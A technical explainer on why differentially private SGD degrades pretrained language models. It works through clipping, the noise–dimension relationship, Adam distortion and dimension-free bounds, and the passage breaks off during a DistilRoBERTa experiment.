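# Why differentially private SGD makes large pretrained language models worse: clipping bias, noise and model dimension, and memory cost

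## What DP-SGD does to a training step and how much accuracy it costs

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains machine-learning models on sensitive data while limiting how much any single record can influence the finished model. Someone who inspects the model therefore cannot infer with confidence whether a given record was in the data. Engineers apply DP-SGD to language models because they can memorize and reproduce passages of their training text, including names and phone numbers. A language model trained with DP-SGD usually performs worse at its task than the same model trained without it, and training takes more memory and computing time. Researchers disagree about which part of the method causes the drop in performance.

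Most research on DP-SGD for language models concerns fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a very large body of general text and continues training it on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's emails or a hospital's notes. For each example, a loss function measures how badly the model predicted the correct text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per trained parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Adam, a common alternative for language models, also keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, which it uses to give each parameter its own step size.

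### The guarantee and the record it protects

Let M be a randomized training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output here is the trained model. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy, and when both are 0 the record makes no difference. At ε = 3, its presence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 20, and at ε = 8 by a factor of about 3,000. δ is a small allowance for exceeding these factors. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, set it to 1/(2n), where n is the number of training examples. ε = 8 is a common setting in research on language models. The factor of 3,000 is a worst-case bound,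 so the actual protection may be stronger than it suggests.

The practitioners' guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that a privacy guarantee means little unless one knows what counts as a record. In the classification tasks of Li and colleagues, a record is the input text with its label. In their dialogue task, it is a description of the speaker, the conversation so far and the reply to be predicted. Other researchers cut text into pieces of fixed length and protect each piece, or protect each user, meaning all the data from one person.

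The choice matters because the same private fact can appear in many records. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned models on 33,508 deduplicated Enron emails, counting each email as one record. A single block of contact details, with a phone number, a fax number and an email address, still appeared in 925 of them. Email-level differential privacy bounds the influence of each of those emails separately, which is much weaker protection than hiding the phone number. User-level protection would suit this case better, but the data do not divide neatly into users, because an email has one sender and often several recipients, and it may quote someone else's text.

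The guarantee also covers only the records used in fine-tuning. Whatever the model memorized in ordinary pretraining stays outside it.

### One step, in order

The algorithm took shape in papers from 2012, 2013 and 2016, which *Beyond Membership* (2025) credits as its origin. One step goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Each of the n training examples enters it independently with probability B/n, so B is the expected batch size and the actual size varies a little.
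2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient: replace g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is the clipping threshold.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to the sum. Each of its d coordinates, one per trained parameter, receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
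6. Divide the result by B.
7. Pass this noisy average to SGD or Adam, which updates the parameters.

In a model with two parameters, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. With C = 1, clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. Clipping leaves a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) unchanged because its length, 0.5, is less than 1.

The update needs no further protection, because any calculation on a differentially private result is equally private as long as it does not use the data again. Adam can therefore compute its running averages from the noisy gradient without weakening the privacy guarantee. This version of Adam is called DP-Adam.

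The worked examples throughout use an illustrative run of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with d = 125 million trained parameters, a batch size of B = 1,024, a clipping threshold of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 0.8. Li and colleagues use the same model and batch size by default, but they set C to 0.1. In the illustrative run, DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to every coordinate of the summed gradient. Dividing the sum by 1,024 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.00078 per coordinate. Because C = 1, this is also the noise-batch ratio, σ/B.

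### Why the gradient needs a maximum length

Noise can hide a record only if the record's effect has a known limit. The technical name for that limit is sensitivity: the largest distance by which a result can move when one record changes. Pillutla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, set out the standard recipe, the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normal noise with a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity. An ordinary gradient has no maximum length. One strange example could produce a gradient a thousand times longer than the rest, and no noise level chosen in advance would be sure to cover it. After clipping, adding or removing one record moves the sum by at most C, so noise of σC is enough. (Some researchers define neighboring datasets by replacing a record instead. The sum can then move by 2C.)

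In the running example, one record can shift the averaged gradient by at most 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. The noise along the direction of that shift has a standard deviation of 0.00078. An observer trying to tell whether the record was in the batch therefore sees a single draw from one of two bell curves whose centers are at most 1.25 standard deviations apart. The observer will guess better than chance but will often be wrong.

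The same picture explains why σ does not depend on d. Adding or removing the record moves the clipped sum by at most C in d-dimensional space. The noise has the same spread in every direction, and it looks the same with or without the record in directions perpendicular to that movement. An observer can therefore learn about the record only along the direction of movement, where the gap is at most C and the noise has standard deviation σC, regardless of the number of parameters. Pillutla and colleagues prove in general that the privacy of one application of the Gaussian mechanism depends only on σ.

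### From a privacy budget to a noise level

Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one leaks a little information about the training records. A privacy accountant is a program that adds up this leakage, computing ε from σ, the sampling rate B/n, the number of steps and δ. More steps raise ε. A lower sampling rate reduces it, because a record outside the batch has no direct effect on that step and the observer does not know which records the batch held. A record also affects later steps indirectly, through the parameters it has changed, but Pillutla and colleagues show that the analysis need not include this effect when the noise is Gaussian.

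In practice, people choose ε and δ, fix the batch size and the number of steps, and then search numerically for the σ that meets the privacy target. The calculation does not depend on model size.

Ramesh, Pillutla and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, list the conversion for one small GPT-2 experiment, with a batch size of 64 and 15 passes through the data:

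| Noise multiplier σ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting ε | 1,311 | 108 | 30 | 13 | 6.4 |

These values hold only for that run, but they show how ε depends on σ. Without noise, ε is infinite, and adding a little noise lowers it only to values that offer almost no formal protection. Once σ is near 1, a moderate increase halves ε.

Accountants have improved over time. The 2016 paper on DP-SGD by Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant. A later method used Rényi differential privacy, a related definition that is easier to add up over many steps. Newer programs track the whole distribution of the privacy loss at each step, and according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) they often give the tightest bounds known. A tighter bound lets the trainer use less noise for the same stated ε. The gain over the Rényi method is modest. Li and colleagues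 calibrated their dialogue models to ε = 8 with Rényi accounting, and a newer numerical method gave about 7.1 for the same runs.

Many combinations of batch size, number of steps and σ give the same ε, but they do not all protect equally well in practice. Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on profiles of fictional authors at ε = 8, then asked it for each author's genre. Under some settings the model revealed the genre for more than 80% of the authors tested, and under others for very few. Their code also shuffled the data instead of sampling each example independently, so the usual privacy accounting does not exactly describe their procedure.

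### Where the loss could enter

DP-SGD adds clipping, noise and separate per-example gradients to ordinary training, and each may make the model worse. Clipping shortens only the long gradients, so the average of the clipped gradients can differ from the true average in direction as well as length. This distortion is called clipping bias. The noise is added to all d coordinates, so its total length grows with the number of parameters even when σ is fixed. Separate gradients take up memory. In the running example, a direct implementation would store up to 1,024 gradients of 125 million numbers each, where ordinary training needs one, and this limits the models and batch sizes a machine can handle.

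### How large the loss is

Li and colleagues made an early measurement of the accuracy loss in a dialogue experiment. They fine-tuned three models on Persona-Chat, a collection of about 130,000 training entries in which people chat in the role of a described character. The models were the GPT-2 from the running example, a larger GPT-2, and DialoGPT-medium, which is the same size as the larger GPT-2 but was further pretrained on conversations. The main measure was perplexity on held-out replies, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 18 corresponds to a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

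| Model | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.52 | 23.57 | 24.59 |
| GPT-2-medium | 15.40 | 19.25 | 20.68 |
| DialoGPT-medium | 14.28 | 16.79 | 17.64 |

At ε = 8, perplexity rose by 27% for GPT-2 and by 18% for DialoGPT-medium. Human ratings of DialoGPT-medium's replies fell less, from an average of 3.26 without privacy to 3.09 at ε = 8, a difference well within the margin of error. At ε = 3 the average was 2.82. The reference replies in the dataset scored 3.74. The private DialoGPT-medium at ε = 8 had a lower perplexity than the non-private winner of a public competition on this kind of dialogue, whose perplexity was 17.51.

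Li and colleagues got these results using a batch size, learning rate and clipping threshold that they had tuned for private training on another task. They found that with badly chosen settings, a privately trained model can perform hardly better than one with random parameters, so some of the poor results in earlier work came from the settings rather than from privacy itself.

Most of the drop in performance in the table has already occurred by ε = 8. GPT-2's perplexity rises by about 5 points between no privacy and ε = 8, and by only 1 more point between ε = 8 and ε = 3. This fits the steep relation between σ and ε, because going from ε = 8 to ε = 3 requires only somewhat more noise. Most of the noise and all of the per-example clipping are introduced together in the step from no privacy to ε = 8, so the table can't be used to determine which of them causes the drop.

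These models are small and old by now, but the gap remains. *DP-SelFT* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which parameters to train, describes the difference between private and non-private fine-tuning as substantial, even for methods that update only a small part of the model.

Ramesh and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy differently, by counting false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, using LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They chose GPT-J because its pretraining data are public and end in 2020, so they could pick Wikipedia articles that could not have been in those data. They picked 124 articles on artificial intelligence and 231 on science. They mixed these with 20,000 other articles, cut the text into sequences of 512 tokens, treated each sequence as a record, and trained the model to write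 an article from its title.

The model wrote articles on the test topics, and another language model split each one into single claims and checked every claim against the real Wikipedia article. FactScore is the percentage of claims that the Wikipedia article supports. The "format only" column below is for a model fine-tuned without privacy on Wikipedia text that included none of the new articles, so its fine-tuning covered the task but not the facts in those articles.

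| Test articles | Before fine-tuning | Format only | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, on AI | 32.9 | 30.3 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| New, on science | 52.1 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 56.1 |
| Already in pretraining data | 29.7 | not reported | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.4 |

The drops of 2.5 to 6 points on the new articles are large relative to what fine-tuning gained. On the AI articles, non-private training added 4.8 points to the original model's score. Private training added 0.9 points at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the model finished 1.3 points below where it started. Compared with the format-only model, the ε = 8 model gained 1.3 points and the non-private model gained 7.4. On the science articles, private training kept a bit more than a third of non-private training's improvement over the original model.

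In the bottom row, which covers articles already in the pretraining data, private and non-private models scored about the same, so private fine-tuning did not damage what GPT-J knew. It mostly failed to add new knowledge, and the model made up answers instead. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, the non-private model recognized it as an AI model but got its purpose wrong, while both private models repeatedly described it as a video game.

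If each generated text counts as a separate observation, all the differences between private and non-private models on new articles are statistically significant. In a stricter test by topic, one of them, ε = 16 on the AI articles, is not significant. Five graduate students rated claims from 30 AI articles at ε = 16. Among the better texts, the share of claims they judged true fell from 0.51 to 0.43, and the share supported by the source fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the automatic checker's, but both showed a drop in accuracy.

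A more serious problem is that the private and non-private runs also differed in other training settings. The non-private run used batches of 8 for 15 passes through the data, while the private runs used batches of 4,096 for 20 passes and a much larger scaling factor on the LoRA matrices. Large batches are normal for private training, so this is a fair comparison of two working recipes, but it does not separate the effect of clipping and noise from the effect of the other settings.

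Perplexity would not have revealed the problem. The private models often produced text with lower perplexity than the non-private model did, and it contained more errors. (This is the perplexity of the models' own writing, so it does not contradict the Persona-Chat figures, which concern replies written by people.)

In the GPT-2 experiment behind the table of σ and ε, Ramesh and colleagues held the clipping threshold at C = 1 and changed only the noise. They invented facts about fictional places, such as the name of a capital, and repeated each one between 1 and 60 times per pass over the data. With clipping but no noise (σ = 0), pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 a fact needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. The number of repetitions needed at each ε would not carry over to a typical fine-tuning run, because the batches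 were tiny. With σ = 0.7 and B = 64, the noise-batch ratio is 14 times that of the running example.

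## The view that noise grows with the number of parameters

On this view, large models do badly under DP-SGD because the noise overwhelms the gradient. The privacy accountant sets σ without regard to model size, but DP-SGD draws a random number for each trained parameter. A larger model therefore receives more total noise for the same ε, while clipping limits its gradient to the same maximum length. In 2021, Li and colleagues described this view as widely believed, but they went on to dispute it.

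### The length of the noise

Let z be the noise that DP-SGD adds to the summed gradient. Each of its d coordinates has mean zero and variance σ²C². Dividing the sum by B divides the variance by B², and the squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates, so

E‖z/B‖² = dσ²C²/B².

The typical length of the noise is the square root of this, √d · σC/B. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) gives the same formula. With σ, C and B fixed, doubling d doubles the squared length of the noise.

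In the running example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00078 in each of 125 million coordinates. The length of the noise vector is about 0.00078 times the square root of 125 million (about 11,180), or about 8.7. This length hardly varies from one draw to the next, because large and small values balance out over so many coordinates.

The average of the clipped gradients has length at most 1. It reaches 1 only if all 1,024 gradients point the same way and each is at least as long as the clipping threshold. If they were all at right angles to one another, the average would have length at most 1/√1,024, or 0.031, and the noise would be 280 times as long. Changing the threshold C does not affect this comparison, since the noise and the longest possible average are both proportional to C.

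The table repeats the calculation for a model with 7 billion parameters and the same B, C and σ. The last row gives the angle between the clean average and the noisy average in the best case, when the clean average has length 1. At 90 degrees, the noisy average would have no component in the direction of the clean one.

| | d = 125 million | d = 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per coordinate | 0.00078 | 0.00078 |
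| Length of the noise | 8.7 | 65 |
| Squared length of the noise | 76 | 4,272 |
| Greatest length of the clipped average | 1 | 1 |
| Angle between clean and noisy average, best case | 83.5° | 89.1° |

### From noise to lost progress

Noise does harm through the curvature of the loss. Because the noise has zero mean, its effects on the loss would cancel on average if the slope were constant, however long the noise vector. At the bottom of a valley, though, a random step to either side raises the loss.

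A second-order expansion makes this exact. Let L(w) be the loss at parameters w, ∇L its true gradient, ḡ the average clipped gradient, ξ = z/B the noise in that average, η the learning rate and H the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss. SGD moves the parameters from w to w − η(ḡ + ξ), and the new loss is approximately

L(w) − η ∇L·(ḡ + ξ) + ½η² (ḡ + ξ)ᵀH(ḡ + ξ).

Now average over the noise. The term ∇L·ξ vanishes because ξ has mean zero, and so do the products of ḡ with ξ. That leaves ξᵀHξ, which is the sum of H_ij ξ_i ξ_j over all pairs of coordinates. Different coordinates of the noise are independent, so ξ_i ξ_j averages to zero unless i = j, when it averages to (σC/B)². The noise therefore raises the expected loss after the step by

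½ · η² · (σC/B)² · tr(H).

Here tr(H), the trace of H, is the sum of its d diagonal entries, or the total curvature of the loss over all directions. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives this term for a clipping threshold scaled to 1. The paper also includes a term for the random differences between batches, which ordinary SGD has too.

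If the curvature has the same value h in every direction, tr(H) equals hd. The noise term is then ½η²h · dσ²C²/B², so the loss of progress is proportional to the squared length of the noise, and hence to d.

Suppose, as a best case, that every per-example gradient has length 1 and points the same way, so that clipping changes nothing and the average equals the true gradient. Without noise, one step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η − ½η²h. The best learning rate is 1/h, which lowers the loss by 1/(2h). With the noise of the running example, the step lowers the loss by η − ½η²h(1 + 76), so the best learning rate and the resulting reduction in loss are both 77 times smaller. At 7 billion parameters, both are about 4,300 times smaller.

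The error left by one draw of noise also persists into later steps. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) contains an exact formula for the extra loss after many steps when the loss is quadratic, meaning that H is the same everywhere. If the noise in each step is independent, as in DP-SGD, the extra loss after K steps is

½ · η² · (σC/B)² · Σ tr(H(I − ηH)^(2j)), summed over j = 0, …, K − 1,

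where I is the identity matrix. The powers of I − ηH describe how later steps undo earlier errors, quickly in directions of strong curvature and slowly in directions of weak curvature. In a short run little gets undone, and the total is close to K times the one-step cost. In a very long run with a small learning rate, each curved direction ends up contributing about η(σC/B)²/4, however weak its curvature. Weakly curved directions do less damage per step, but they accumulate it for longer. For long training this strengthens the case that the number of parameters matters, provided the loss curves at least slightly in most directions.

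Fine-tuning is usually short, though, so the size of tr(H) matters, and it doesn't necessarily grow with d. Bu and colleagues tracked tr(H) in ViT-Base, an image-recognition model, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. When they trained the model from scratch, tr(H) rose to a large value within 5 passes through the data and stayed high until about the 40th, but it fell quickly when they fine-tuned a pretrained copy. The same noise can therefore harm the same architecture by very different amounts.

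### Worst-case bounds for convex problems

The expansion covers SGD on one loss surface. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, asked what any differentially private algorithm can achieve. They studied convex losses, for which a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Such a loss has no valleys in which training can get stuck short of the minimum. They measured the excess empirical risk, which is the training loss at the private solution minus the lowest training loss available. In the worst case it is of order

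G · D · √(d · log(1/δ)) / (nε).

- G is the greatest length that the gradient on a single example can have.
- D is the diameter of the region in which the parameters must stay. (Earlier, D stood for a dataset.)
- d is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples.
- ε and δ are the privacy parameters.

Bassily and colleagues state their results for the sum of the losses instead of the average, and their upper and lower bounds have different logarithmic factors. Li, Liu and colleagues give the form above in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022).

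The upper bound comes from an algorithm much like DP-SGD, which takes about n² steps and uses one random example in each. The lower bound applies to every algorithm that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so no private training method can beat it on the hardest problems. In a simple example of such a problem, each record is a list of d attributes, and the loss is linear and lowest when the parameter vector points toward the average record. Finding the minimum privately then amounts to publishing d averages privately, one for each attribute, and earlier work had established how inaccurate such averages must be.

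With G, D, n, ε and δ fixed, going from 125 million to 7 billion parameters multiplies the bound by √56, or about 7.5. Keeping the bound constant would require 7.5 times as many examples. With n = 130,000 (roughly the size of Persona-Chat), ε = 8 and δ = 1/(2n), the expression is 0.04·GD for the smaller model and 0.28·GD for the larger. The excess loss cannot exceed GD anywhere in the region, so 0.28·GD would be a large excess. However, the theory leaves out constant factors, so only the ratio between the two figures is reliable.

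The dependence on d is steeper for strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With G and D set to 1, the lower bound for these losses is of order d/(n²ε²). This bound is smaller in absolute terms when training is feasible, but it rises 56-fold between the two model sizes.

"Worst case" means that an error of this size is unavoidable for some dataset and some loss. A particular fine-tuning task may be much easier, for instance if only a few directions of the gradient matter. The bound applies to excess loss, which is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss the same model could reach. A larger model may have a lower minimum, so its final loss can be lower even if its excess loss is greater. The comparison above also holds D fixed. In versions of the theory without a bounded region, the distance from the starting point to the solution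 replaces D. Pretraining may leave a large model close to a good solution, and if this distance shrinks as models grow, it can offset some of the increase in √d.

The theorem also assumes a convex loss, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. The theorem therefore neither guarantees that DP-SGD will reach a given loss on GPT-2 nor proves that it must fall short by a given amount.

### A 2026 lower bound for DP-SGD itself

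Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, proved a limit specific to DP-SGD. They considered linear regression, in which the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs and training has to recover the true weights. The expected squared distance between DP-SGD's weights and the true ones is at least of order

d/n + min{d³ log(1/δ)/(ε²n²), 1}.

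The first term is the ordinary error of estimating d quantities from n examples, and it would remain without privacy. The second term comes from the noise, and it falls below 1 only when n exceeds roughly d^1.5 · √log(1/δ)/ε. With 1,000 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 107,000 examples, again ignoring constants. Without privacy, the error falls below 1 at around 1,000 examples.

In this setting the true weights become steadily less important from the first to the last, so an algorithm designed for this pattern could concentrate on the early ones. DP-SGD cannot use the pattern because it adds the same amount of noise to every weight.

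The theorem's assumptions favor the noise view. Nishikawa and colleagues draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere, which makes the curvature equal in all directions, so tr(H) grows in proportion to d. They also require a clipping threshold C of order d or more. Because the squared noise is proportional to dC², this requirement accounts for two of the three factors of d in d³. A lower threshold would reduce the noise but increase clipping, a case the theorem does not cover. The theorem also requires more examples than parameters, whereas the Persona-Chat runs had about 130,000 examples for at least 125 million parameters. The theorem shows that dimension can severely harm DP-SGD on a simple problem, but it does not quantify the effect for a language model.

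Nishikawa and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune an image generator on sets of only 128 pictures. DP-SGD's results became substantially worse as ε fell from 16. Their method adds noise once, to a short numerical summary of the dataset, and a second network turns the summary into LoRA weights. Its results stayed nearly constant down to about ε = 1. They had trained the second network on 30,000 public pictures of the same kind, but DP-SGD still did worse than their method when they first fine-tuned its starting model on those pictures.

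### How noise distorts Adam

Noise harms DP-Adam in a second way. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of a running estimate of its squared gradient, so a parameter with small, steady gradients moves about as far per step as one with large, steady gradients.

DP-Adam uses the noisy gradient in its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. The noise has mean zero, so it doesn't bias the first average, but squared noise is always positive, so it raises the second. Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, show that it adds (σC/B)² to the expected squared-gradient estimate of every parameter. If two parameters have steady gradients, one a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and the other ten times it, ordinary Adam would give them equal steps. With the added term, the first parameter's step is about a tenth of the second's. Changing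 the learning rate can't fix this, because it scales both steps equally.

The variance of the noise added to each parameter does not depend on d, but the noise matters more as d grows because the clean average is spread over more coordinates. In the running example, the variance is 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ per parameter. The clean average has a squared length of at most 1, so with 125 million parameters its mean square per coordinate is at most 8 × 10⁻⁹. The noise variance is at least 76 times larger, which matches the ratio of the squared lengths. At 7 billion parameters, both ratios are at least 4,272.

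Tang and colleagues measured the effect on SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with B = 256, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.4. Near the end of training, the mean squared-gradient estimate without noise was 4.0 × 10⁻¹², while the noise added 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 6,000 times as much. Adam therefore divided almost every parameter's gradient by the same number, which turned it into DP-SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients. When they ran this algorithm with a matching learning-rate schedule, its training loss followed DP-Adam's almost exactly.

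They also tested this distortion separately from the random perturbations that the noise causes. They trained with clipping but no noise, added a constant to the squared-gradient estimate, and retuned the learning rate. Performance fell as the constant grew, so the distortion alone hurts performance on this task.

The proposed remedy, DP-AdamBC, subtracts the known amount (σC/B)² from the estimate. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the amount depends only on the training settings. On SNLI, it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 56.1% at ε ≈ 7, but only from 44.7% to 45.2% at ε ≈ 1, where plain DP-SGD reached 48.0%. The model was a pretrained BERT-base with its last block and classifier reset to random values, so these figures do not describe ordinary fine-tuning.

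Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025), in *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, argue that correcting for the noise is the wrong goal, because Adam is supposed to adapt to the gradients it receives, and those contain noise. They also found a problem that grows with d. The running estimate of the squared gradient fluctuates, so when the true value is tiny, subtracting the expected noise makes the estimate negative for many parameters. The algorithm must replace these negative estimates with a small positive constant, and dividing by a very small constant produces huge steps. Avoiding this requires B/σ to grow at least in proportion to √d, so a model 56 times larger needs a ratio 7.5 times larger.

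Most of the proposed repairs did worse than plain DP-Adam when used to train TinyBERT, a language model with a few million parameters, to predict tokens. The one that did better rescales each gradient using Adam's estimates from the previous step before clipping and adding noise, then reverses the scaling, so parameters with small gradients receive less noise. Noise clearly distorts Adam, but it is uncertain how much of the lost accuracy a repair can recover in a large language model.

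### The evidence behind the view

Li, Liu and colleagues trace the conventional wisdom to the convex bounds and to measurements in which the noise was much longer than the gradient. In *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made such measurements at the start of training in ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, with 20 to 110 layers. They concluded that as a model grows, its gradient becomes "submerged in the added noise".

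Yu and colleagues then tried to reduce the noise with gradient embedding perturbation, which uses 2,000 public images to find a limited set of directions that contain most of the gradient. The method splits each private gradient into a part along those directions and a remainder, then clips and adds noise to each part separately. The remainder still has d coordinates, but it is short, so they could clip it at 2 instead of the 10 they used for whole gradients. Releasing two parts requires extra noise, but the noise vector added to the remainder is still about 3.5 times shorter than the one in standard DP-SGD with the same σ.

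On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a 20-layer ResNet reached 90.4% accuracy without privacy and 56.4% with standard DP-SGD at ε = 8. The new method reached 74.9%, recovering a little over half of the loss. This is good evidence that noise caused much of the loss, although the method also used public images and changed the clipping. The network was trained from scratch, as were the small image models in the experiments of Zhang and Xie.

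Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with different batch sizes and measured the ratio of the length of the average clipped gradient to the length of the noise over the first 30 steps. Runs with a higher ratio produced better text. All the runs had the same number of parameters, so the experiment links noise to text quality but doesn't test whether adding parameters makes the text worse.

Comparing training from scratch with fine-tuning gives a reason to doubt this view. Bu and colleagues cite results for GPT-2 trained without any public data, in which BLEU, a score for overlap with human-written reference texts, fell from 65.7 without privacy to 15.5 at ε = 3. Li and colleagues started from the pretrained GPT-2 and reached about 62 at the same ε, on a task of turning tables into sentences. Pretraining prevented most of the drop in BLEU, although it did not reduce the number of parameters.

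## The view that only a few directions of the gradient matter

Pretrained models do much better under DP-SGD than one would expect from the length of the noise vector. One explanation is that this length overstates the harm. If nearly all of the gradient lies in a few directions, and the loss barely changes in the others, most of the noise does little harm. Li, Liu and colleagues made this argument to explain why fine-tuning all the weights of a large model with DP-SGD often reduces accuracy only moderately.

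In the running example, the noise has length 8.7 over all 125 million directions. Within any 100 directions fixed in advance, its length is 0.00078 × √100, or 0.0078. This is less than 1% of the clipped average's maximum length, and the noise within those 100 directions would have the same length in a model with 7 billion parameters. The rest of the noise still moves the parameters, and how much this harms the model depends on how the loss changes in the other directions.

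### Restricted Lipschitz coefficients

The convex bounds of Bassily and colleagues use a single number, G, for the greatest length of a gradient. Li, Liu and colleagues replace it with a sequence of numbers. Choose k perpendicular directions, remove the part of the gradient that lies along them, and measure the length of the remainder. The restricted Lipschitz coefficient G_k is an upper limit on that length. Formally, there must be a projection P_k onto a k-dimensional subspace such that

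‖(I − P_k)∇F(w)‖ ≤ G_k for every w,

where F is the average loss over the training set and w is the parameter vector. G₀ is the ordinary limit on the gradient's length, and G_d is 0 because nothing remains once all d directions are gone. The same k directions have to work at every parameter setting, which makes this a demanding condition.

The theorem covers convex losses for which G_k ≤ G₀ · k^(−c), with c greater than 1/2. For these, the excess training loss of DP-SGD is at most of order

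G₀ · D · (√log(1/δ) / (nε))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. The number of parameters does not appear. With c = 1 and the Persona-Chat values (n = 130,000, ε = 8), the expression is about 0.0002·G₀D for a model of any size. The older bound, which also leaves out constant factors, gave 0.04·GD at 125 million parameters and 0.28·GD at 7 billion.

The algorithm in the theorem differs from the one people run. It uses one example per step, needs no clipping because the theorem assumes bounded gradients, and adds a penalty that pulls the parameters back toward their starting point. It also takes on the order of n² + d·log²d steps, so training time still depends on d even though the error no longer does. For Persona-Chat, n² alone is 17 billion steps.

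### Why the number of parameters drops out

For a convex loss, the excess loss at w is at most the dot product of the gradient with the displacement of w from the minimum. Bounding this product separately for the k strongest directions and for the rest still gives a bound that depends on d. Within the k directions, noise displaces the parameters by an amount proportional to √k. The rest of the gradient is short, with length at most G_k, but it multiplies a displacement that noise has made as large as √d.

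Li, Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the space more finely. The first group has k directions, and each later group doubles the total, to 2k, 4k, 8k and so on. Getting from 100 directions to 125 million takes about 20 doublings. In the group that begins after the first K directions, the gradient has length at most G_K and the noise displacement grows as √K. If G_K falls as K^(−c), the product of the two falls as K^(1/2 − c). When c is greater than 1/2, each group contributes less than the one before by a constant factor, so the total stays bounded however many groups there are. At c = 1/2, the groups contribute about equally, so the total grows with the number of groups.

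The last step is to choose k, the number of directions to keep. A larger k lets in more noise but leaves less of the gradient outside those directions. In the Persona-Chat illustration with c = 1, the two effects balance when k is about 4,400.

Ma, Marinov and Zhang (2022), in *Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization*, reached a similar result by analyzing curvature. The privacy term in their bound on test loss is proportional to tr(H) · log(1/δ)/(ε²n), where H is an upper bound on the curvature at every parameter setting. The trace also multiplies the noise in the second-order expansion. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, each example x contributes curvature proportional to xxᵀ, whose trace is the squared length of x. If no input is longer than 1, the trace stays below a constant however many parameters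 the model has.

These results apply only when the parameters can move without a boundary. Removing the boundary is not enough to remove d from the bound, because Liu and Lu (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM* that the worst-case excess loss still grows in proportion to √d. They take a hard problem on a bounded region and extend its loss beyond the boundary, adding a penalty proportional to the distance from the region. If a private algorithm returns a point outside the region, moving it to the nearest point inside cannot raise the loss and uses no private data. A private algorithm that beat the √d rate on the extended problem would therefore also beat it on the original one, which Bassily and colleagues had shown to be impossible.

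Liu and Lu get their sharpest bound from a loss that sums the errors in all d coordinates with equal weight. No small set of directions contains most of this loss's gradient, so G_k stays large until k is close to d. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Li, Liu and colleagues. Whether d matters in fine-tuning depends on whether a few directions contain most of the gradient there, which has to be measured.

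### The DistilRoBERTa experiment

Li, Liu and colleagues measured it on DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. They fine-tuned the model at ε = 8 on SST-2, a set of more than 60,000 movie-review excerpts labeled positive or negative. They trained only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. These matrices have about 7 million parameters. Accuracy was roughly 90% with privacy and 92% without.

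The model needed only about 200 updates, but they ran 2,000 to collect more gradients. At each update they recorded the average clipped gradient before adding noise. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation among the 2,000 recorded gradients. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how much of the recorded gradients lies along it. The largest 1,000 singular values fell roughly as k^(−0.6), where k is the value's rank.

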